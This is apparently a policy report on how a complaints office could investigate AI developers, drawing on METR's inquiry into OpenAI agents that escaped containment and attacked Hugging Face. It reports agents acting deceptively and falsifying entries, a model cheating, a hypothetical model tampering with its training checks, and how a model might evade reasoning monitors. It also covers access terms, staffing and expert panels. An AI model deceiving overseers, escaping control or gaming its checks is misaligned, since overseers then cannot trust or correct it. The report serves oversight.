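The team therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model whose cheating METR had documented in June. Sol searched the full set twelve times, each time for one type of behaviour, and rated what it found from 1 to 5 for importance. It then wrote well over a thousand pages of summaries, which the investigators spot-checked against the transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to take in much of the analysis from three of the searches, so by the end their reading time was scarcer than computing.

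METR caught several mistakes. Sol overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified entries. The team later wrote a search specifically for them, but it missed at least one case the team knew about.

Sol also tended to side with the agents it was reading about. Wijk called it "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of Sol review the same events, it suggested that the first copy had, if anything, been too harsh.

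The most uncomfortable problem is that Sol was itself under investigation, since about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of it. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported the investigators' warning that relying on AI could weaken their findings. METR argues that it could not have investigated on this scale in the time it had without AI. That seems right, but it does not justify using Sol in particular.

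An office would do better to use a model that played no part in the events. If the company objects to sending its confidential transcripts to a competitor, the office could run a model with public weights on its own computers, though such a model may be less capable. To test whichever model it chooses, the office can plant transcripts with known false entries among the real ones and count how many the model finds. A person should also read every passage that a finding depends on.

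### The limits on the inquiry and the argument about independence

OpenAI set the period the inquiry covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions, mainly about which models were involved, what they did and how they reasoned. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in July for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, but an office should notice when a company adds one whose answer may spread the blame.

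The agreement left out much of what an employee might complain about: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, whether its own investigation was any good, whether the incident was part of a pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search them. They could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers had no access either. Without the model, nobody could test whether it behaved differently under other conditions.

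OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR says it also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

Critics concluded that this was not an independent inquiry. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in the *Guardian* that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). Other critics argued online that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident, which gives it a reason not to offend the company.

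Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". They noted that a team inside OpenAI had seen some of this activity in late May, about a month before the period that METR could examine. If an employee had complained that managers ignored that early warning, METR could not have determined whether she was right.

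METR partly concedes the point about goodwill. In a footnote, it says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that it knew during the inquiry that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says these considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its substantive claims. It also points out that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered questions readily and twice invited the team back to fill gaps it had identified. The Decoder reported in the summer that METR wanted independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious incidents. METR regards this inquiry as a strong precedent.

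The critics are right that a company can keep the most damaging matters out of a report, without anyone writing a false word, by choosing the dates, questions and redactions. But their argument gives little reason to doubt what METR found within those limits. The sampling test exposed a large gap in OpenAI's selection of transcripts, which OpenAI confirmed and then mostly filled. METR's account of that one week therefore deserves a fair amount of trust, but nothing can be concluded from what the report leaves out about the months before and after.

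### Checking a company's argument from documents

A year earlier, METR had done a kind of review that needed fewer resources. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether the evidence supported that conclusion.

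Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its internal teams, samples of data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on. It then asked more questions in writing and in calls with staff, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. An office could usefully ask that too, although a company can only report complaints it knows about.

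METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought some of Anthropic's reasoning was overconfident. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal with almost no reasoning, and so write nothing that a monitor could catch. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR's list of significant problems fell from six to three.

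A review like this is good at finding weak arguments but much less likely to find a false figure or a missing test, because the company supplies the evidence and the reviewers mostly accept it. If the engineer's company had mentioned the longer run in its internal papers and dismissed it for a poor reason, METR's 2025 method would probably have caught that. If the papers had left the run out, only a search of the company's records would have found it. An office might sensibly start with the documents, which takes less time and access, and investigate inside the company if the answer depends on facts the documents can't establish.

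### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Both methods depend on employees who are willing to talk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, five weeks after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the inquiry. He and Balesni were also lead authors on the 2025 paper that urged developers to keep models' reasoning monitorable.

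The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that the violations OpenAI alleged included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. A week later, after the researchers had gone public, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no further details.

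In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without examples, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean it suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

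Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief outsiders could overstep a rule about what to share, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly against someone whose warnings had become a nuisance. To find out, an investigator would need the messages themselves, the written policy, any instructions Korbak had about METR, and examples of how OpenAI treated other staff who had shared similar material.

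Korbak had permission to talk to METR and still lost his job, apparently over how he did it. Whoever is right, another employee in that position has good reason to say as little as possible or to have a lawyer check every answer. Wang warned that colleagues would now expect to be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. An office may therefore find a company's staff less open than before, even if the company has signed a generous agreement to cooperate.

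The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors the following month. Someone already working inside could ask for records on the day of an incident. The METR team arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the period it examined ended, and in that time a company may delete logs or switch off a model.

Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI when an employee approaches them without approval. That rule might have spared Korbak some trouble, since an employee who talks with the company's approval can point to it afterwards. But the engineer needs an office she can talk to in confidence, which could then ask embedded assessors for technical facts without mentioning her. Before relying on their answers, the office should check whether the assessors' contract lets them share their findings and whether the company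 can edit those findings.

### Access terms to secure

An office should settle its terms of access before it needs them, because a company has much less reason to be generous after someone accuses it of wrongdoing. The office can use the inquiry at OpenAI as a guide to what to ask for.

| What the office should secure | What happened in the METR inquiry |
|---|---|
| The office chooses the questions and dates, and can widen both if the evidence leads elsewhere | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides had to agree the questions |
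| The company preserves all relevant records, including a runnable copy of the model, from the day it learns of the inquiry | OpenAI kept the main model encrypted and the team could not run it |
| The company explains in writing how it selected any records, and provides a second source to check them against | The team learned how OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts only on its second visit |
| Investigators can search the company's systems, or sit beside an employee who does | The team could only ask for datasets |
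| Staff have written permission to speak, and investigators can meet them in private | OpenAI later dismissed its main technical contact, who says it objected to how he had communicated with METR |
| The office chooses the model it uses for analysis and has enough computing to run it | The team relied on free credits for a model that was under investigation |
| The office decides what to publish | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |

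An office with legal powers can require most of this. Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body for serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for the board, which can also issue subpoenas, talk to employees and hire outside experts. Arnold and Llerena would limit the AI body to incidents that meet clear criteria, and would give some confidential information legal protection.

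An office without such powers has to bargain, and it probably won't get everything. Its first priority should be getting the company to preserve records, because it can negotiate for better access later but cannot recover a deleted log. Its second should be a way to test whether the records are complete. If the company refuses either, the office can still look into the concern, but it should say publicly that the company refused.

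Permission for staff to speak needs particular care after the dismissals at OpenAI. The agreement should name the employees who may brief the office, specify what they may share and through which channel, and state that the company will not punish them for sharing within those limits. Each named employee should have a copy. If the company later objects to something an employee said, it should have to identify the statement in writing to both the employee and the office.

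The office also has to choose witnesses in a way that doesn't expose its source. If only four people opened the file that contained the 27, it can interview all four, along with several colleagues who never saw the file, and ask everyone the same questions. The engineer's interview should be no easier than the others. An investigator who already knows her story may be tempted to skip questions, and her colleagues could notice that her interview was shorter.

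The model may be the hardest item to get. A company can have good reasons to encrypt a model that has just attacked another firm. An encrypted model can still be restored, so the office can ask the company to do this for a few supervised experiments on computers without an internet connection. If the company considers even that too dangerous, the office should explain in its report which questions remain open.

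### How to report the finding

The company's right of reply should have a fixed deadline, perhaps two weeks, and the company should support any factual correction with evidence. The office can print remaining disagreements in an appendix. The office should decide emphasis and tone. If the company calls a sentence "misleading", it may have found a real error, so the office should ask what is wrong before changing anything. The office should also keep every draft and a list of the changes the company requested, so that a reviewer can later see which ones the office accepted and why.

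Some redactions will be justified, because transcripts and training records can contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack. The office should mark each redaction where it occurs and give the general reason. METR did this for most of what OpenAI removed from METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

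In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions in Anthropic's own report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the need for secrecy outweighed the public's interest in each case, and whether anything missing affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise one of them, and Anthropic did. An investigating office could have someone who took no part in the investigation ask the same four questions about its own report. The access agreement would have to let that person read the full text.

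Finally, the office should state how confident it is in each finding and why, because a single overall rating would hide differences between findings. METR rated each of Anthropic's main claims separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and whether METR agreed. It also sorted its objections by whether they cast doubt on the report's conclusion, so readers could see that METR disputed several steps in the argument but still accepted the conclusion.

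In the engineer's case, the office might report with high confidence that the model honestly solved at least 22 of the 27 tasks, because a specialist had read all 27 transcripts and a second specialist had checked her doubtful cases. It might have only moderate confidence that the company ran no other long tests, if the job list covered company computers but not rented ones. It might have low confidence about why the published report omitted the run, if two of the four people who drafted it had declined an interview. The office should add that a job list for the rented computers and the two missing interviews could change its conclusions.

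## Hiring specialists or borrowing them on secondment

To check all three of the engineer's complaints, an office needs someone who can read evaluation transcripts, someone who has trained large models and someone who can judge whether an access log is complete. One person rarely has all three skills. The office can hire these specialists or borrow them on secondment, a temporary posting during which they keep a job to return to. The choice depends mainly on how often the office needs each skill and how long it can wait to get it.

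### The smallest useful team

| Skill | What the person does | How often the office needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and statistics | Screens concerns, reads transcripts, repeats tests, works out whether chance explains a result | Every week |
| Investigation | Interviews staff, builds timelines, protects the source | Every week |
| Data engineering | Loads and searches large sets of records, tests whether they are complete, runs the AI tools that help read them | Every week during an inquiry |
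| Large-scale training | Reads run configurations, reward designs and training logs | A few times a year |
| Security forensics | Traces who had access to what, and judges whether the logs can prove it | A few times a year |

A new office could start with an investigator, a data engineer and two evaluation specialists. It needs the second specialist to check the first one's doubtful judgments and reread a sample of the concerns she closed. With only one, the office would also lose its most important skill if she resigned.

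For the other two skills, the office can compare the cost of hiring and borrowing. Suppose a training specialist costs $350,000 a year to employ or $2,500 a day to borrow. Employing her is cheaper only if the office needs her for more than 140 days a year. If three inquiries each need 20 days of her time, borrowing costs $150,000.

Finding a specialist to borrow and getting her through security checks takes time. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, the relevant ones may be gone before a borrowed security specialist can start work. The office should therefore arrange secondments in advance.

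METR's job advertisements are a useful guide to what to look for. The advertisement for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* requires strong software engineering, speed and the ability to spot bugs in transcripts, but lists understanding of research as a bonus. Someone who meets that description could repair a broken harness but still be unable to tell whether 3 successes in 10 differ meaningfully from 6 in 10. At least one of the office's two evaluation specialists should therefore be good at statistics.

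For security work, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* role requires experience of investigating severe incidents from start to finish, and enough knowledge of how developers train and deploy models to work out why something went wrong. Experience of formal investigations, for example in law enforcement or transport safety, is only desirable. An office that has a source to protect needs that experience, and if its security specialist lacks it, its investigator should work beside her.

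METR expects these specialists to spend up to several weeks at a time inside a developer, probably with one to four colleagues. A team of four could therefore handle only one such inquiry at a time and would have almost nobody left to screen new concerns. It would also need support staff. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff and seven people in operations.

The first specialist is the hardest to choose, because nobody in the office can yet tell a good candidate from a merely confident one. According to its *Careers* page, METR relies on practical tests and usually an in-person trial of about two days. An office could pay an outside specialist to prepare a similar test using transcripts with a few planted faults, such as a broken tool and a copied answer. The candidate would have to find the faults and explain them to the investigator, since the people who decide a case will often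 be lawyers.

### Pay and recruitment

Money may not be enough to hire these people. In August 2026 Business Insider reported that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had raised the funds to expand but couldn't find enough researchers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* repeats the report's figures of about 35 employees and salaries of up to $503,000, and adds that METR has since secured about $71 million in commitments. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, quotes a METR researcher as saying that the shortage limits how many questions the organisation can study.

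METR has raised its pay a great deal. One of its older advertisements offered $158,000 to $276,000, while its *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, from spring 2026, offered $250,000 to $450,000, though the jobs may not be equivalent. METR competes with companies that also offer stock, which it can't. TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* cites a recruiting specialist who puts senior AI salaries at $300,000 to $650,000.

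Governments pay much less. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) full technical pay scale runs from £65,000 to £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for specialists in controlling and investigating AI agents. AISI adds a pension contribution of almost 29% of base salary, but roughly 40 to 50% of each package is an allowance that doesn't count towards that contribution. At the top level, the contribution is worth about £21,600.

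AISI's maximum pay has also stayed at £145,000. An older advertisement, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, lists the same figure, although base salary then made up slightly less of it.

| Employer and work | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| METR, security forensics | $402,048–$578,583 |
| METR, running evaluations | $286,000–$503,000 |
| Technology companies, senior AI jobs (TechTarget) | $300,000–$650,000 |
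| AISI, technical jobs | £65,000–£145,000 (up to about $195,000) |
| US federal agencies, ordinary pay scales | Up to just under $200,000 |
| European Commission, contract specialists | Starting basic pay well under €100,000 |

Federal pay scales matter for the US government's testing centre, long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Commission's pay scales matter for the EU's AI Office. METR's lowest offer for a forensics specialist is about twice the most that AISI normally pays staff below its senior leaders.

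AISI has recruited roughly 100 people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a government "tour of duty". AISI can offer them early access to new models, plenty of computing power and the chance to publish.

An office that handles confidential complaints can't promise specialists many chances to publish, but it can offer them access to internal records that very few outsiders see, and work whose findings may change what a company does. METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks more company employees might join METR if there were a clear regulatory system, according to 金融界. He has an interest in saying so, but it seems plausible that an office with legal powers would find hiring easier than one that depends on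 companies' goodwill.

Hiring is also slow. One technology executive told TechTarget that jobs that once took two to three months to fill now take four to six or more. Government offices then have to vet the new employee. According to AISI's *Careers* page, some of its jobs require clearances that usually depend on at least two years of recent residence in the UK. A British researcher who has just returned from working for a developer in San Francisco might not qualify, although she may be exactly the person the office wants. An office that starts recruiting in January is unlikely to have a full team before the summer.

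### An illustrative budget

Suppose an office employs six specialists (the team of four, plus one for training and one for security) at an average salary of $350,000. Their salaries come to $2.1 million a year. If the office also conducts five inquiries a year that each use $400,000 of computing, it spends another $2 million, almost as much as it spends on salaries.

The $400,000 figure comes from METR's Hugging Face inquiry, so it is high for an inquiry into an employee's concern. The table shows how the total varies with inquiry size and pay. A small inquiry uses $40,000, enough for the 80 attempts at a simulated network attack costed earlier.

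| Assumptions | Salaries | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay of $350,000, five large inquiries | $2.10 million | $2.00 million | $4.10 million |
| Same pay, one large inquiry and four small ones | $2.10 million | $0.56 million | $2.66 million |
| METR's forensics pay (midpoint $490,000), five large inquiries | $2.94 million | $2.00 million | $4.94 million |
| AISI's top salary ($195,000), five large inquiries | $1.17 million | $2.00 million | $3.17 million |

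These totals leave out pensions, payroll taxes, lawyers, support staff and travel. Even without these costs, $4.1 million is a lot for a public body. CAISI receives about $10 million a year for all its work, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The article gives the centre's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

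Computing is the harder cost to predict. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that rapidly rising costs are already straining the people who test frontier models. An office may have no large inquiry one year and three the next, so it should try to get a reserve that it can carry over. If it has to return unspent money every year, it may be unable to afford a large inquiry that begins late in the budget year.

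The office also has to protect its own files. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. It also advertised for a full-time head of security, a job previously spread across several teams (METR, *Chief Information Security Officer*). The office would have even more to lose from a breach, because its files name people who have reported their employers.

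### How secondment works

In an ordinary secondment, the specialist, her home employer and the host sign an agreement. She remains employed by her home employer and returns there at the end, but the host directs her daily work. Her home employer often continues to pay her salary and bills the host for all or part of it, though the details vary between schemes.

| Scheme | Who takes part | Who pays | How long | What the person returns to |
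|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of federal agencies, state and local governments, universities and approved non-profits | The two employers agree how to split the cost | Up to two years, with an extension of up to two more | Her existing job |
| US Tech Force | Mostly new recruits early in their careers, with some managers on leave from partner companies | The federal government pays the recruits | Up to two years | Recruits have no guaranteed job, but partner companies have agreed to consider them |
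| Secondment into the UK civil service | Staff of companies, universities and other outside bodies | Usually the home employer, which bills the department | The agreement sets the length, often up to two years | Her existing job |
| EU seconded national experts | Mainly staff of member states' public bodies | The home employer pays the salary and the Commission pays allowances | Usually six months to four years | Her existing job |

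The Intergovernmental Personnel Act excludes private companies, so a US agency cannot use it to borrow a researcher from OpenAI. But the Act also lets federal agencies lend staff to states, so California's Attorney General, who may receive concerns under SB 53, could borrow an evaluation specialist from CAISI, if CAISI could spare one.

In December 2025 the US government announced Tech Force, which aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists and whose partners include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Most participants take a fixed-term job rather than a secondment. An early-career engineer could help a complaints office with its data engineering, but is unlikely to have made decisions about a frontier training run. Managers on leave from partner companies might have, but they would return to companies that the office may have to investigate.

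Secondments within one government are often simpler and can be part-time. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, split her time between that job and her new role as the Prime Minister's AI adviser from August 2025, according to the government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). An office that needs a security investigator only occasionally could borrow one for two days a week on similar terms.

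Under any scheme, the agreement should state that the office alone directs the secondee's work on cases, and that her home employer will not ask about them. The office should write her appraisal for the period, because if her usual manager writes it, she may wonder how a finding that embarrasses an important partner of her employer will affect her next promotion. The agreement should also settle who covers any gap between her usual pay and what the office can afford, and it should guarantee her job in writing. AISI warns in its advertisements that secondees may not get the same benefits as its direct employees.

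Short secondments provide less working time than they appear to. If a specialist needs two months to learn how the office works and one month to hand over her cases, a one-year secondment leaves nine months of full work, or 75% of her time. A two-year secondment leaves 21 months, or almost 88%. The office should count a secondment's length from the end of vetting, since a specialist can do little useful work until she can open case files.

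### Universities, other agencies and AI companies

Universities are a good source of statisticians and of people who study how evaluations go wrong. These specialists are also relatively cheap. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, recently advertised a permanent job in its defence and national security programme at £82,500. An academic can judge whether the company's 50 tasks support its conclusions, and her university has little to lose if she decides that they don't. But she may never have seen a frontier training run, and her career depends on publishing, which the office will mostly have to forbid.

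Other public agencies can lend security investigators who already hold clearances and know how to handle evidence. But an agency may recall its staff in an emergency. A large cyberattack by AI agents would probably bring the office new concerns in the same week that the national cybersecurity agency wanted its investigator back. The secondment agreement should require enough notice for a handover, or name a replacement.

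A safety institute can lend evaluation specialists, but they may know less about training. The Indian Express reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train and create the top models. Someone who had spent three years at AISI might be ideal for assessing the engineer's complaint about the cyberattack test but poorly prepared to assess the one about nine days of training with a faulty reward.

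For that complaint, the office would benefit most from someone who currently works on large training runs, and nearly all such people work for AI companies. She would know how often reward faults occur, how quickly a competent team notices them and whether nine days is unusual. But if she works for the engineer's company, she can't credibly judge it. If she works for a competitor, the engineer's company could reasonably object to letting her read its training configuration, which may be among its most valuable secrets.

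The office could instead ask her general questions without showing her the company's records. In the engineer's case, it might ask how long a run normally continues after someone notices that the model is tampering with its checks. Her answer would help the office's staff interpret the records, but they would have to spot anything unusual about the case themselves. A former company employee may notice more, but her knowledge starts to go out of date when she leaves, and her shares and recent employment raise questions about her impartiality.

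### When in-house skills go out of date

Permanent staff remember earlier cases. If a second employee complains about the same company's tests a year after the first, permanent staff know which logs were missing last time and which explanation turned out to be false. They can also keep a source's identity within a small group. However, some of their knowledge may be out of date.

Evaluation skills go out of date quickly. In April, Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest problems in METR's main set of tasks, which made the upper limit of the model's abilities very hard to estimate. METR is now working on a replacement and has begun to measure how models tend to behave and how well people can monitor them. A specialist who knew only the old test would have to learn a lot within about a year.

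*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, summarises a METR investigation which concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If it is close to correct, experience of a developer's methods will lose its value sooner than it did two years ago.

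Other skills last much longer. Statisticians have used Fisher's exact test since the 1930s, and an investigator who can put a nervous witness at ease will still be able to do it in 2030. Security forensics falls in between, because the software changes but investigators still need the habit of looking for a second source. It therefore makes most sense to employ people for their lasting skills and to renew or borrow skills that go out of date.

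Formal training helps only a little. AISI gives its staff five days a year for learning, which is generous compared with many employers but short for a field that changes this fast. Quiet periods are more useful if the office plans for them. METR expects its forensics specialists to practise, build tools and improve their methods between investigations, and it may also have them attack its own systems to find weaknesses. The office could do the same, and could lend an evaluation specialist to an independent evaluator for three months a year.

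The office can also test whether its specialists have fallen behind. Once or twice a year, they could try to reproduce a recent published result on a public model. If they repeatedly score far below the published figure under the same rules and budget, their elicitation methods are probably out of date. Corrections from companies are another sign. One correction to a basic fact in a draft report means little, but five in a row suggest that nobody on the staff knows how developers work now.

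An office can also lose its in-house expertise when people leave. AISI's careers page lists Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal under their former positions, as chief scientist and research director. If one resignation leaves a complaint waiting four months for someone who can read a transcript, the team was too small. The screening records should show such delays if staff note which skill each waiting concern needs.

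### What secondees take with them

The main reason to borrow a specialist on secondment is that her knowledge is current, but she takes everything she learns at the office back to her employer. That may include one company's security weaknesses, another's training methods and the name of the engineer who raised the concern. A confidentiality agreement lets the office punish a disclosure if it can prove one, but does little to prevent subtler uses of the information, such as steering her employer away from a technique she saw fail at a competitor.

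The investigator can withhold the source's name from the secondee and give her a technical question with only the records she needs to answer it. This protects the source well when the record is a training log that hundreds of people could open, but poorly when it is a file that only four people opened, particularly if the secondee used to work with one of them. Before she sees any records, the office should show her a list of the teams involved, without identifying the source, and ask whether she knows anyone on them.

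The opposite problem is that a secondee leaves without passing on enough. If her successor has to reread transcripts she has already read, or ask the company for records it has already supplied, the handover has failed. The company will notice, and may reasonably doubt that the office understands its own case. A permanent employee should therefore work alongside every secondee and be able to explain each finding without her. The office can check this a month before she leaves by having that employee present the case to someone who has never worked on it, while the secondee listens and notes what is missing.

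## Convening an expert panel

Competent specialists disagree on some questions, so hiring or borrowing one more will not settle them. The engineer's complaint about training could easily raise such a question. Staff might establish that the model was rewarded for nine days for tampering with its checks, but still not know whether that was long enough to leave a lasting habit. The office can then convene a panel of outside experts, who all consider the same question and give the office their opinions.

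### Six choices in designing a panel

The office must first choose between keeping a standing list of experts and forming a new panel for each case. A standing list is faster, because the office can finish security checks and confidentiality agreements in advance. A new panel can fit the question better, but recruiting it may take weeks, and the company may suspect the office of choosing people who already agree with the office. A sensible compromise is to keep a standing list of perhaps 30 experts and draw three to five of them for each case.

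To pick panel members, the office should write down the skills the question requires before it looks at any names. It can then draw at random from the people on the list who have those skills and no conflict of interest. Different backgrounds also help. Suppose each of five members has a 70% chance of answering a technical question correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five learned the same methods at the same company and tend to make the same mistakes, the majority may do no better than one member alone.

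All members should receive the same papers: the facts both sides accept, the facts in dispute, the question, and the records needed to answer it. Staff should not share their opinion until each member has written down a first view, since members may otherwise drift towards the staff's view. The office should also list what it has withheld, so that members can ask for anything they need.

The panel should be able to question both sides. The company's staff can answer on a call, while the engineer can reply in writing through the office. Each side should also be able to respond to the other's technical points. Otherwise the panel may rely on a mistake that could easily have been corrected.

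A vote gives the office a clear answer, but the result alone doesn't show whether the members split three to two or agreed unanimously, or whether they had the same reasons. Separate opinions show this, but a lawyer may struggle to apply five of them to one case. The office could first ask each member for a short written answer, as in the Delphi rounds that Third Opinion offers, and then ask the group for a joint opinion with any dissents attached.

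Finally, the office has to decide whether the panel's view is binding. An advisory panel is usually better, because the office will have evidence the panel has not seen and remains responsible for the finding. But the panel offers little protection against pressure on the office if the office can quietly ignore it, so the office should have to explain in writing any decision to depart from the panel's view.

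### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created a standing panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules and allows up to 60 members. The European Commission (2025) chose the maximum in its call for applicants. Members serve renewable two-year terms, during which they may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare other interests, including relevant ones of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

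The Commission must appoint between one and three panel members from each country in the EU and the wider European Economic Area (EEA), provided that qualified people apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country could supply a suitable expert. Zenner wanted fewer generalists and more people who had tested frontier models from outside the companies that develop them.

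The quotas did not keep such people out. The European Commission's list has members from all 27 EU countries and 11 from outside the EEA. It includes Hjalmar Wijk, who took part in METR's inquiry at OpenAI, and Miles Brundage, lead author of the auditing proposal discussed earlier. The list does not show whom the Commission would have chosen without quotas.

For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. If they need a developer's records, the rapporteur must first get the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission obtains the records, only the rapporteur and contributors may read them.

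The panel's strongest power is to issue a qualified alert, which formally warns the AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a concrete risk at EU level or be powerful enough to fall under the AI Act's stricter rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or require the developer to take measures. The AI Office may instead close the alert without acting.

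An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. If an alert depended on a developer's confidential records, only three members would read them, so at least 28 of the 31 in the majority would be voting without having seen them. Restricting access limits leaks and would help conceal the identity of an employee whose concern prompted the case, but it gives the three readers a great deal of influence. An office that copies this arrangement should have them write separate accounts of what they found, so that the other members can see any disagreement.

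Two other rules would make the panel less suitable for employees' concerns. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so their work on an alert they initiated themselves would be unpaid. The panel can hold hearings to gather evidence, but the Commission publishes who took part, so an employee who wants to stay anonymous could not participate.

The panel is still new, and nobody has yet shown publicly how it would handle an employee's complaint. The Commission announced its members on 1 June 2026 and called a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model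 had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November to plan its initial work. The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no qualified alert.

### NASA's Engineering and Safety Center

NASA has a much longer record of getting second opinions on disputed technical concerns. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators found that NASA's safety organisation lacked the expertise and resources for independent technical reviews, according to NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions About the NESC*. NASA responded later that year by setting up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC).

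The NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) has a small permanent core and can call on about 1,100 specialists, organised into teams by discipline. NASA (2023) reports that 73% of the specialists work elsewhere in NASA, and most of the rest in industry. For each assessment, the NESC assembles a group from these teams, which can run tests and build its own computer models. A review board, which had about 35 members in 2008, meets weekly and votes on major decisions. The board seeks consensus and records the views of members who disagree.

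The NESC has a budget that the programmes it questions do not control. Klamper put it at about $50 million a year in an interview with the centre's first director. The NESC also accepts requests from people with a technical concern, and in 2012 NASA's *Organization Structure* gave a postal address for anonymous requests. However, the centre's ordinary paperwork can reveal who made a request. The form for NASA's *Corrosion Evaluation of Dragon Heat Shield for Reuse* (2022) has the requester's name near the top. An AI office should keep the employee's name in a separate file that no panel member can open.

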